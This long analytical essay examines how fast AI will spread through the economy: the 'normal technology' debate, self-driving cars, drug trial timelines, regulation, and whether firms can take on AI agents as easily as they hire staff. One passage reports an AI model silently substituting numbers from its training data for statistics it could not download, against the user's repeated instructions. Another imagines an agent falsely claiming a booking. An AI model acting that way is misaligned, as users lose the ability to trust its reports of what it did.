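Electrification is evidence of how slowly organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the real world slows down the technology itself, and their main example is the self-driving car.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars follow a similar loop, in which better software lets them test the cars in more realistic conditions, and the tests produce better data that improve the software. This loop has taken more than twenty years. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, but a car that makes a mistake may kill someone, so developers can expand each round of testing only a little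 beyond the last.

Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By a standard statistical rule, a company that wants to be 95% confident that its self-driving cars do no worse needs them to drive about three times that distance, 300 million miles, without a death. A thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take six years to drive that far. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulation, so they haven't had to wait for the full distance. But they can only collect the miles faster by putting more cars on the road before anyone knows that the cars are safe.

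The public's tolerance for failure has also affected which companies succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast Waymo, which expanded cautiously and has the best safety record, with Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause success, though they are judging from a handful of companies. They left open the case of Tesla, which was also aggressive and was facing lawsuits and regulators.

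By the spring of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. This success took two decades, which fits the argument well, but technical limits may also explain the delay. For much of that time the cars couldn't perceive and predict well enough, and longer testing with the methods of 2005 wouldn't have fixed that. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, usually without a crash. If AI systems learned from as little practice as people do, the same public caution would slow them much less. Most of the twenty years of work also doesn't need to be repeated, since a company can copy working driving software into every car it owns.

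Medicine gives clearer evidence that developers need to see a tool in real use to find its errors. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In old records, a prescription pointed to the patients who had sepsis, but the tool was supposed to warn doctors before they prescribed anything, when that information didn't yet exist.

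Partly for this reason, organisations making serious decisions about people have kept to old methods. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software to predict whether someone will, for example, commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and they found none that used modern methods such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

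Narayanan and Kapoor make a weaker claim about work that isn't dangerous. Much of an organisation's knowledge was never written down, so AI systems may have to learn it on the job, sometimes separately in each firm, and firms may refuse to share the data.

### Cotra's objections

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, expects much faster change. She and Narayanan discussed the argument in detail in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025.

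Her main objection was that AI systems may learn a skill where mistakes are harmless and then apply it where they aren't. She imagined that ten million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the real examples that an AI lawyer needs from ten million to ten thousand. If a firm could supply a thousand examples a week, ten million would take almost two centuries, and ten thousand would take ten weeks. The delay could therefore shrink this much even if people stayed just as cautious.

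Narayanan agreed that this is the right thing to watch. Strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis", but he hadn't seen it yet. As a toy example, he plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first, so he wins every time. When he asks why he is so good, a model may answer that he must be skilled at reading robot minds. Its training included text about the game, but it fails to account for the fact that players normally move at the same time, while in a chat they take turns. He doubted that better reasoning would make up for such a poor understanding of context, but said that experiments could change his mind.

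Cotra also disputed Narayanan's account of reliability. He tends to treat it as separate from capability, and as something developers achieve slowly by dealing with one failure at a time. She suspected that AI systems lacked one or two abilities, above all noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Once they had these at a human level, they might quickly become reliable in every field. Narayanan conceded that the gap between capability and reliability does not logically have to take a long time to close, but said he thinks it most likely will.

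This is a large concession. If Cotra is right, the unreliable AI agents of 2025 lacked capability, and we can learn little from their slow adoption about how firms would treat a reliable agent. The evidence from cars can't settle the question because developers built the cars without the abilities she has in mind.

She still worried that AI companies might use their systems mainly for their own research and put little effort into products, so that outsiders would see few effects until a very capable system arrived. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen through use. He predicted a gradual effect on the rest of the world whatever happens inside the companies.

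Cotra thought they were partly asking about different dates. The last job won't be automated until the most conservative hospital or law firm adopts AI, but she cares more about when the first explosive consequence happens anywhere, especially from harmful uses that go ahead without a regulator's approval.

Narayanan was unusually specific about what would change his views. He would be most convinced if AI developed a real-world skill purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent reliable enough for shopping would be "super convincing" even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. A general assistant that worked well enough in 2025 or 2026 for people to trust it with their email and flights would also be "a big shift".

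These tests are hard to reconcile with the newsletter's advice five months later that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of the normal-technology view. He probably discounts impressive demonstrations but would take dependable performance in real work very seriously. If so, at least some improvements in the models themselves should count against the thesis, and readers who think no news about capabilities could count against it have misunderstood it.

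### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor, the *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini later drafted a joint statement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in Asterisk in November 2025 under the names of Narayanan and Kapoor from one side and Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland from the other.

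The most important agreement concerns what they call *strong AGI*, or "humans in the cloud". They mean systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and work together at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything that people can do, faster and more cheaply. Until such systems exist, all five expect AI to behave as a normal technology. Industries will hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems and build new ways of working around them. When AI automates part of a job, people will move to another part. (The *AI 2027* authors add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.)

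They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed in that case.

In the Bankless debate, Narayanan doubted that superintelligence, even if it arrived, would transform the economy quickly. The joint essay is still consistent with that doubt, because it refers to strong AGI that companies both develop *and deploy*, and someone could agree with it while thinking that deployment would take thirty years. But the essay's definition of strong AGI gives much less reason to expect a long delay. A system that learns a new workplace as well as the best human recruit would need far less help from its employer in learning or redesigning workflows. The main obstacles left would be laws, physical equipment and people's choices.

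Most of the disagreement is then about whether anyone can build such a system soon. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together. They don't think a laboratory can produce it, for instance by training larger language models, because the last stages of learning require slow feedback from real use. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, think AI companies will more likely than not automate AI research within a decade, and that progress will then accelerate dramatically. At the time, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

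Near-term evidence won't easily show which camp is right. Both thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so high scores don't favour either. Neither camp would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time, but won't book London by mistake and then claim to have booked Paris.

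Both camps also want independent audits and much more openness from AI companies, and neither would give current AI systems control of critical infrastructure. Both think it would be dangerous for rapid AI improvement to happen in secret, even though only *AI 2027* predicts an intelligence explosion.

### Larger tasks in 2026

By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI agents could do more without supervision. Google had claimed that a team of its agents built a working operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that students often build simple operating systems as coursework, and that Google hadn't released the code or checked whether the agents had copied it. But they also wrote of growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods, largely alone,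 without getting stuck.

In the June 2026 Hard Fork episode, Kapoor still expected AI to spread through society like a "normal" technology. That forecast can hold even as agents take on longer tasks, if people still have to check the finished work.

Suppose that in 2024 a law firm's AI system drafted single clauses and got one in ten wrong, and that in 2026 it drafts whole contracts of twenty clauses and gets one in ten of those wrong. The firm still can't send anything out unchecked, and its lawyers now have to read an entire contract they didn't write to find the mistake. To them, reliability hasn't improved. But if errors in different clauses are independent, a system that gets nine in ten contracts completely right must get about 99.5% of clauses right, so its error rate per clause has fallen from 10% to about 0.5%.

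Adoption can therefore be slow even when models improve very fast, wherever checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it. Where checking is quick, firms have much less reason to wait. A programmer can run a test on a thousand lines of code in seconds, but no such test exists for a contract. If AI kept improving this way, it would take over larger and larger pieces of work while a person remained responsible for each piece. Narayanan and Kapoor predict roughly this future in their essay, with people increasingly employed to specify and supervise what AI does.

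Law also shows why more output may not bring more benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, each has to answer twice as many, and the dispute is no better resolved. In their September 2025 guide, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expected competition to absorb gains in scientific research in the same way.

The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in 2026 that the economic half of their case was holding up. GDP growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI. These figures rule out the most alarming short-term forecasts of job losses, but they don't help much in choosing between Kokotajlo and Narayanan, who both expected the economy to look ordinary at this stage.

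Thompson disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, and thought its unpredictable risks justified extraordinary government action. In their reply of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed building up society's defences instead, but they didn't appeal to slow diffusion. They wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI.

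## How much time do regulation, public services and politics add?

Unlike an attacker, a company with a new drug needs permission, and guests on both sides of this argument often discuss medicine. In Cowen's example, a drug arrives in 10 years instead of 20, but patients still wait a long time because, as he told Patel, "our system of clinical trials and regulation" comes at the end. Amodei, also interviewed by Patel, divided the work into discovering the drug, manufacturing it, getting it past the regulator and delivering it to patients, so an AI system that invents a cure has completed only the first step.

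### How long a drug takes

Before selling a drug, a company has to test it on people in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose in a small group, phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and phase III measures its benefits and harms in a much larger group. A regulator then reviews the results. In the United States, this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives typical times for these steps from 2011 to 2020, which add up to 10.5 years.

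The length of the research before clinical trials is harder to measure. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a median of 5.1 years from a company's first financing to phase I, but covers only nine companies.

| Stage | Typical length | Where AI could save time | Where the rules would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research before human trials | About 5 years | Finding a target in the body, designing the molecule | How much animal testing and manufacturing data the FDA expects |
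| Phase I | 2.3 years | Choosing doses, preparing documents | Ethics review of each trial |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | Choosing which drugs and patients to test | When the FDA sees the results |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | Finding patients, analysing results | How many trials the FDA requires |
| Regulatory process | 1.3 years | Checking the application | How quickly the FDA must decide |

If AI made the research before trials instantaneous and changed nothing else, this drug would take 10.5 years instead of about 15.5. That change alone would achieve Cowen's halving only for drugs that spend a decade in the laboratory. To halve the time for the drug in the table, the trials and the review would also have to get about a quarter shorter.

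Trials have recently been getting longer. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025 in *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). One of its executives gives 8.9 years for 2024 in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials also grew by three months. A larger share of cancer trials seems to explain part of the slowdown in enrolment.

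AI may already be affecting which drugs succeed. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75% of AI-assisted drugs at emerging companies passed phase I, well above the rate for comparable drugs developed without AI. They did no better than the others in phase II, and the sample is small. Roland finds no effect yet on the overall speed of development. Fewer failures would give patients more drugs from the same number of trials, but each successful drug would take just as long to develop.

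### What would make trials faster

Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, said in April 2026 that 45% of the time between a phase I trial and an application to the agency is "dead time", spent on paperwork and other administration. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) also quotes the agency's chief AI officer, who thought trials could become as much as 20 to 40% shorter. A 40% reduction would cut the 9.2 years of trials in the table to 5.5. A cure that AI invented in 2028 would then reach pharmacies in 2033 or 2034, even with instant discovery and no review.

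Both officials were promoting a new scheme, so their figures are probably optimistic. Companies normally compile their data and send it to the FDA after each phase ends. Under the scheme, AI sends agreed results to reviewers while the trial is still running, according to BMJ's *US pushes real time clinical trials to eliminate “dead time” in approvals*. The FDA says AstraZeneca and Amgen have started the first two such trials.

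Some of the remaining time depends on how effective the drug is. Patel pointed out to Amodei that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei expects AI to produce drugs whose benefits are "crisp and clear". If a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect it. At the same rate of recruitment, 16 months of enrolment would shrink to four.

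However, a large benefit doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. By the same statistical rule that applies to self-driving cars, ruling out a harm that affects one patient in a thousand requires testing the drug on about 3,000 patients. A company that claims its drug prevents dementia for ten years also has to wait ten years to show it, unless the regulator accepts earlier evidence such as a blood test.

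Existing rules let some drugs through quickly. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that drugs for rare diseases spent a median of 7.2 years in clinical development if they were in the FDA's faster programmes, and 8.2 years otherwise. Adagrasib, a cancer drug, took only 2.9 years. If AI produced many drugs as convincing as today's best, the average development time could fall substantially without any new law.

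The FDA's review is a small part of the total time. Its median length fell from 26.6 months before late 1992 to 9.9 months in the decade after 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, so abolishing it would save less than a year. BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials* describes a voucher scheme, launched in June 2025, that aims to cut the review to one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities. The FDA had approved seven drugs this way by June 2026, when patient and industry groups called for a pause because the agency wasn't open about how it chose them. In February 2026 the FDA also cut the number of late-stage trials it requires from two to one. Companies often ran the two side by side, so this probably saves more money than time.

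Amodei is more worried about the number of new drugs. He expects AI to discover them so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up". The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025. Testing ten times as many candidates would require about ten times as many trial patients, whom AI can't supply.

The Covid vaccines show how much time urgency can save. They went from the laboratory to general availability in the year and a half that Amodei cites, about a tenth of the usual time. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was so common that the trials produced results within months. Few diseases offer both advantages. The polio vaccine was approved in 1955, so the delay is over seventy years rather than the fifty that Amodei mentioned. The remaining task is to deliver it to the places that are hardest to reach. Amodei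 expects markets to get new cures to most people in rich countries, and worries more about Africa, India and rural Mississippi.

### Clark on health care and government

Drug trials are a poor guide to how quickly the rest of health care can adopt AI. A hospital can use AI to write notes or schedule operations without a ten-year study, so something else must explain why hospitals are slow to adopt it.

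In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, Cowen (2025) asked Clark which parts of the economy AI would change last. Clark chose the skilled trades, especially gardening, because customers pay for a certain person's taste. In office work, he expected sales and deal-making to change last. Anthropic still used people to sell its AI model, Claude, although Claude could probably have written the pitch.

He expected the strongest legal obstacles in health care, where the standards for handling personal data would have to change before AI could use medical records. When his baby bumps her head, he asks Claude for reassurance while he phones the advice nurse. But he can't give Claude's assessment to his health provider, and he has to go through a person to get a prescription. His family benefits from AI immediately, but the health system saves no labour, so figures for health-care productivity would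 not include that benefit.

Cowen thought government would be the last to adopt AI, since some agencies still use software from the 1960s. Clark disagreed, because he expected national-security agencies to move quickly and voters' impatience to push other agencies to follow. He said large established companies might resist more than governments in some areas.

Cowen then asked how a housing or education department could ever replace half its staff with AI. It might first need to hire more people to manage the change, and he didn't see who they would be or what they would cost. Clark answered that this would work only once AI was powerful enough to help plan the change. Such AI would deal with the staffing problem by lowering the cost of its own adoption. But the change would still require political will, which Clark said was "where this all might break down".

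### Why Clark forecast 3 to 5%

Anthropic has predicted Amodei's "country of geniuses" for late 2026 or early 2027. Yet Clark told Cowen in March 2025 that he expected the American economy to be growing by only 3 to 5% a year a decade later. Cowen's extra half a percentage point would bring annual growth to about 2.7%. Amodei, Clark's co-founder, told Patel that growth might reach 10 to 20%.

Clark gave two reasons. The first was that AI would create a very fast-growing part of the economy, but one that started small, while large parts such as health care stayed slow. Suppose that the fast part is 5% of the economy and grows by 25% a year, and everything else grows by 2%. Total growth in the first year is

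0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 3.2%.

This is at the bottom of Clark's range, but the fast part gets bigger every year. Total growth passes 5% after about five years and is close to 9% after ten. A small base therefore explains modest growth at the start, but not in 2035. For Clark's forecast to hold, the fast part must also slow down, or its prices must fall so quickly that people spend little more on it. The second possibility is cost disease, which he didn't mention.

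His other reason was that whenever AI researchers have tried to move into the physical world, they have met "10,000 problems that they thought were paper cuts" but that together were fatal. He gave self-driving cars as an example. He had also just read a paper on training humanlike robot hands in which the best success rate was 60%, and he said he wouldn't buy a robot butler that dropped his baby four times in ten.

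The robot hands are an example of a missing capability rather than slow adoption, so better robots would undermine this part of the forecast. Clark accepted this, and named AI systems that could build and automate factories as the development most likely to prove him wrong. He also said that he had consistently underestimated AI progress, and that many of his colleagues would call him an unrealistic pessimist. Amodei expects the same capabilities to reach robots after a delay of "another year or two".

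Clark put the chance that AI would add nothing to growth at less than 1%. He thought that outcome would require something like a war over Taiwan, or regulation heavy enough to stall AI as it had stalled nuclear power. But he saw a high chance of a political movement that would try to freeze many human jobs "in bureaucratic amber".

Cowen wondered whether that might be the best available outcome. People would keep their jobs and have somewhere to go in the morning while AI did most of the hard work, and in return they would accept the technology, much as a welfare state can make free trade acceptable. Clark doubted that protected jobs would feel meaningful. The effect on growth depends heavily on the kind of protection. If a law keeps a clerk on the payroll while AI does the work, the economy loses whatever else the clerk could have produced, but if the law forbids AI to do the work, the economy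 loses the AI's output as well.

### Opposition in 2026

Cowen told Patel in 2024 that he expected "much more opposition" once AI started to change what the world looks like. He had in mind people who could see the benefits but had raised their children for a different world, and he didn't expect fear of catastrophe to be the main source. He called the dispute a "massive fight" and declined to predict who would win.

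By 2026, governments were taking some measures that could slow AI and others that could speed it up. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. This is the measure most likely to slow *development*, because AI companies need electricity to train new models as well as to run existing ones. The delay should be modest unless other states copy Texas, because companies can build elsewhere.

California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. The ban only slightly affects how employers use AI, since a manager can still read the system's recommendation and sign it. If managers have to investigate each case properly, the law will take more of their time, but it won't affect how fast the models improve.

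Illinois passed an audit law in the same year. Audits slow development if a company must wait for the result before it trains or releases a model, and they slow use if customers must wait. If the company can carry on in the meantime, an audit requires money and staff time but doesn't delay development or use.

Patel's example was a Tennessee bill from December 2025 that would make it an offence to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. The bill would restrict AI development itself, but only for one kind of product. Amodei called it "dumb" and pointed out that the vast majority of such state bills never pass. But he had opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, because it included no federal rules to replace them.

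By contrast, a European Union law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay makes AI easier to use in the meantime but has little effect on its development. The White House's refusal to restrain AI slows neither its development nor its use. President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

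These events only partly support Cowen's prediction. Opposition appeared before most people's working lives had changed much, so the prediction hasn't yet been tested under the conditions it describes. The measure with the most direct effect on development also concerned electricity and buildings, which people may notice well before changes in office work. Texas might have paused approvals for any industry that wanted so much power.

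Amodei thinks that money will usually overcome opposition in rich countries. His evidence is the sale of advanced chips to China, which he opposes. He believes that almost everyone in Congress has reasons to stop the sales, but that they continue because they are so profitable. However, those profits go to a few large companies that can lobby for them, whereas the gains from letting software practise medicine would be spread over millions of patients and the losses would fall on doctors, who are well organised. Clark's example of nuclear power also shows that regulation can hold back a useful technology for decades.

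### Rivalry with China

Guests with short timelines reply that governments will cut their rules for fear of falling behind other countries, in the extreme case as they would in a war. Clark expected only a "very small minority" of countries to refuse AI. Drug trials are a good test of whether competition leads governments to cut rules, because the United States spent 2026 trying to win trials back from China.

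In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), the senior official Karim Mikhail writes that reform is needed because phase I trials that may take two years in the United States take nine months in China. The government had announced its reform programme, Operation TrialBlazer, on 22 June. Fierce Biotech's *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials* reports that the FDA's part of the programme aims to cut phase I timelines by 6 to 12 months. Much of the saving should come from asking companies for less data. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says that some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first trial needs.

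Drug companies can also run trials in countries with lighter rules. In Australia, they can give the first doses within five or six weeks, without a regulator examining the data first, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*. China offers some drugs a review in 30 working days. The FDA will generally accept evidence from either country, so companies can avoid slow American rules for their early trials without waiting for reform. This helps the case for short timelines more than the American reforms do.

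But the American response was slow. China overtook the United States in phase I trials in 2021, and the reform came five years later. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reports that the FDA formally announced its pilot programme for first trials on 15 September 2026. By comparison, Kokotajlo's scenario allows about one year for the whole economy to change. The reform may also miss the main problem. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official, says in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out* that the major delays in early trials happen at the sites that run them, not at the agency.

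Rivalry can also produce new rules. Members of the House of Representatives told the FDA to simplify applications to start human trials, but in the same report they floated a ban on using Chinese data in those applications. According to the BioSpace opinion piece *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*, nearly 80% of American biopharma companies contract with Chinese manufacturers, and Congress has legislated to wind down such ties over several years. A company that loses its Chinese data and its Chinese manufacturer could easily be delayed by more than the year that TrialBlazer promises to save.

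## Can a firm take on AI agents more easily than it hires people?

A bank that wants AI to write its software often doesn't need permission from anyone outside the bank. Patel thinks that when such firms are slow to use AI, the reason is the AI's limitations, because they would already have bought any system that could do an employee's work. Some researchers call such a system a "drop-in remote worker", as Tawil notes in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

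### Patel's argument in steps

Patel put the argument to Amodei in a few sentences. He had written a fuller version two months earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and risky.
2. An AI system that could do an employee's work would be easier to take on than an employee.
3. If such a system existed, firms would therefore already be spending trillions of dollars a year on it.
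4. They are spending nothing like that.
5. So no such system exists, and slow uptake shows that the models lack some ability the work needs.

Amodei accepts that AGI doesn't exist yet, so he isn't using diffusion to excuse weak models. He objects to the claim that firms would buy a capable system almost at once. If that claim is right, the diffusion lag nearly disappears once AI is good enough, and Kokotajlo's one-year forecast becomes easier to believe.

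The wage figure is about right for a $100 trillion world economy, since about 60% of output goes to workers, as Patel told Imas and Trammell. But much of that pays farmers, drivers and nurses, whose work a language model can't do. If Korinek is right that 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work, the sum at stake is at most $10–20 trillion.

The step from wages to spending on AI is weaker. If several companies sold equally good AI workers, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $60,000 with $3,000 worth of computing. At that ratio, AI could do $10 trillion worth of work and bring in only $500 billion. Patel himself later gave a reason to expect low prices when he wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that a customer can start a software project with one company's model and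 finish it with another's. Still, Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 was far below even $500 billion, so the conclusion still holds.

### Is an AI system easier to take on?

Employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. Economists call this a lemons market, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI avoids the problem, because a firm can vet one copy and then run as many more as it likes. Each copy could read all the firm's messages and documents in minutes and acquire any skills the other copies had learned.

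Vetting a model is harder than this suggests. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave an example on Odd Lots in June 2026 (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). He had asked Claude to download official statistics from before the pandemic onward. It couldn't get the figures from before 2019 and, without telling him, filled the gap with numbers from its training data, which he had told it several times not to do. He thinks someone without an economist's feel for the data might have missed it. A commenter on Patel's essay added that calculus students make well-known mistakes that a teacher can watch for, while AI models' mistakes are hard to predict. A model's good result on one task is therefore weaker evidence about the next than a student's would be. But this supports Patel's conclusion, since firms that hesitate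 because the models are unreliable are responding to a missing capability.

Today's models also don't pass on what they learn at work, as Patel often complains. If they did, vetting a model once would no longer be enough, because it would change with every week's work. Patel wrote in August that he knew of little research on keeping such a system well behaved, and he asked how developers would stop users from slipping malicious habits into a shared model. His comparison with hiring assumes that a firm can test an AI once and also have it learn like an employee, but a system that learns like an employee would need supervision like one.

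Patel also borrows an analogy from the writer Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. But according to IZA World of Labor's *Skill-based immigration, economic integration, and economic performance*, a country that wants to benefit from skilled immigrants needs policies to integrate them as well as to select them. A foreign surgeon, for example, needs a local licence before she can operate. The analogy works best for jobs such as programming, which need no licence, and Patel agrees that programming is where AI has already proved useful.

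### What Amodei's customers have to do

Large companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months later than start-ups do, even though it must be one of the easiest AI products for a firm to adopt. A developer can set it up alone, and Amodei told Patel that a developer at a large company has no reason to start later than one at a start-up.

In the meantime, Amodei said, the company's lawyers and its security and compliance staff have to approve the purchase, and somebody has to set up access for every user. Senior executives, who may know little about AI, have to understand what the product is and why it is worth, say, $50 million. They then have to explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how to introduce the product to, say, 3,000 developers. After the purchase, the company still has to change its security permissions and perhaps rewrite an old program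 that checks code before release, which he said Claude can do once somebody tells it to.

Hiring also involves lawyers, permissions and budgets, but a large company settled these matters long ago, so each new developer signs the same contract and gets the same access as the last. With AI, the company has to make all these decisions for the first time, but adding another copy afterward takes almost no effort. Amodei is therefore right that the first AI worker takes time to bring in, and Patel is right that later ones are easier to add than people. This delay should last months or a few years, not the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although a company may have to repeat some of the process for each new product.

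The delay also depends on how good the product is. Amodei said many firms find Claude Code so productive that they take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process, and move much faster than when Anthropic sold them plain access to its models. Patel could reply that firms would adopt an even better product faster still. Amodei agrees up to a point, but he thinks even a country of geniuses would not be "an infinitely compelling product". He guessed that its revenue might grow three- to tenfold a year from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars.

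Amodei sells Claude Code and gave Patel no measurements of these delays. Independent evidence comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and their colleagues, whose work Brookings (2026) presented on its podcast. They found that Americans use AI more than Europeans do, although the same technology is available to both. Differences between the two workforces explain part of the gap, but American firms also make AI available to their staff and encourage them to experiment with it. Missing capabilities can't explain the gap, so some of the lag is real. But the lag can't explain why firms aren't spending trillions on AI, because American firms are ahead and aren't spending that much either.

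Some evidence points the other way. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported on a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025, in which AI use had fallen sharply at businesses with more than 250 employees. Waiting for legal review can slow adoption, but it can't easily explain a decline. Firms that stopped using the tools were probably disappointed with them. This was only one survey, though, and it is now almost a year old.

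Patel has long believed that the main problem is disappointment with the models. In June 2025, Patel (2025) wrote that the largest American companies were holding back because it is hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because their management was "too stodgy". In the same essay, he estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He meant this as a low figure, but it leaves room for a considerable lag. A year later, Imas told Patel that you "have to squint" at the employment data to see any effect of AI. If the models of 2025 would eventually replace even 5% of white-collar workers, nearly all of that change was still to come, which is a diffusion lag.

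### The video editor

Patel employs video editors, and he asked Amodei when AI would be as useful as an editor with six months on the job. By then an editor has learned what Patel likes and what his audience wants. AI researchers call this ability to keep learning from experience *continual learning*, and current models largely lack it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that this lack is a major obstacle.

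In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, quotes Patel's account of writing an essay with a language model. The model's first few paragraphs are bad, but after Patel rewrites them, its suggestions become good. When the session ends, the model loses everything it has learned about his style. Zvi thinks Patel could get much better results by putting more work into his tools. Patel had already spent over a hundred hours on them, but Zvi considers that very little compared with what somebody could do.

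Zvi may be right about the podcast, but most jobs consist of hundreds of small tasks, and few firms would put that much work into each one or keep an employee who needed separate training for each. Patel's December essay describes a dinner with a biologist who said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that the laboratory would then need another model for its next small task, and that other laboratories prepare their slides differently.

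Amodei told Patel that a country of geniuses could do the editor's job by using a computer as a person does. It would look through Patel's earlier interviews, read viewers' comments on them, study the history of edits and ask the staff questions. He admitted that the models of early 2026 weren't reliable enough at using computers and that this was holding back deployment. Like Patel, he therefore blames a missing capability, though a different one. Computer use was improving quickly, with scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months.

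Amodei also thinks models can learn a lot from what they read during a task. The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. He said a window of a million tokens holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks. Patel objected that this works in programming because the code is a written record of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a new programmer might need six months to understand the code, whereas Claude just reads it. Both are right, so whether a firm can take on an AI agent more easily than it hires a person depends on how much of the job is written down.

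Video editing is a difficult case. By Patel's later estimate, an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so a three-hour interview would fill the window three times over. Six months of weekly interviews would take 78 million tokens. Transcripts of the same interviews would take only about a million, but they wouldn't show a guest scratching his head, which was Amodei's example of something an editor might cut. Longer windows also take a lot of memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes per token, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens, which is more than twice the size of the model. Amodei regards this as an engineering problem, and developers have found ways to reduce the memory needed.

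In June 2026, Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that longer context windows won't be enough. He thinks models have to store what they learn in their *weights*, the numbers that developers adjust during training. Some developers have models write notes for later sessions instead. Patel compared this to a line of students who have never touched a saxophone, each of whom plays it once and leaves advice for the next. However good the advice gets, the next student still won't play well on the first attempt. The post *Prosaic Continual Learning* is more hopeful, and predicts that notes and longer context windows will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It reports that Claude ignored an irrelevant note, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always brought it up.

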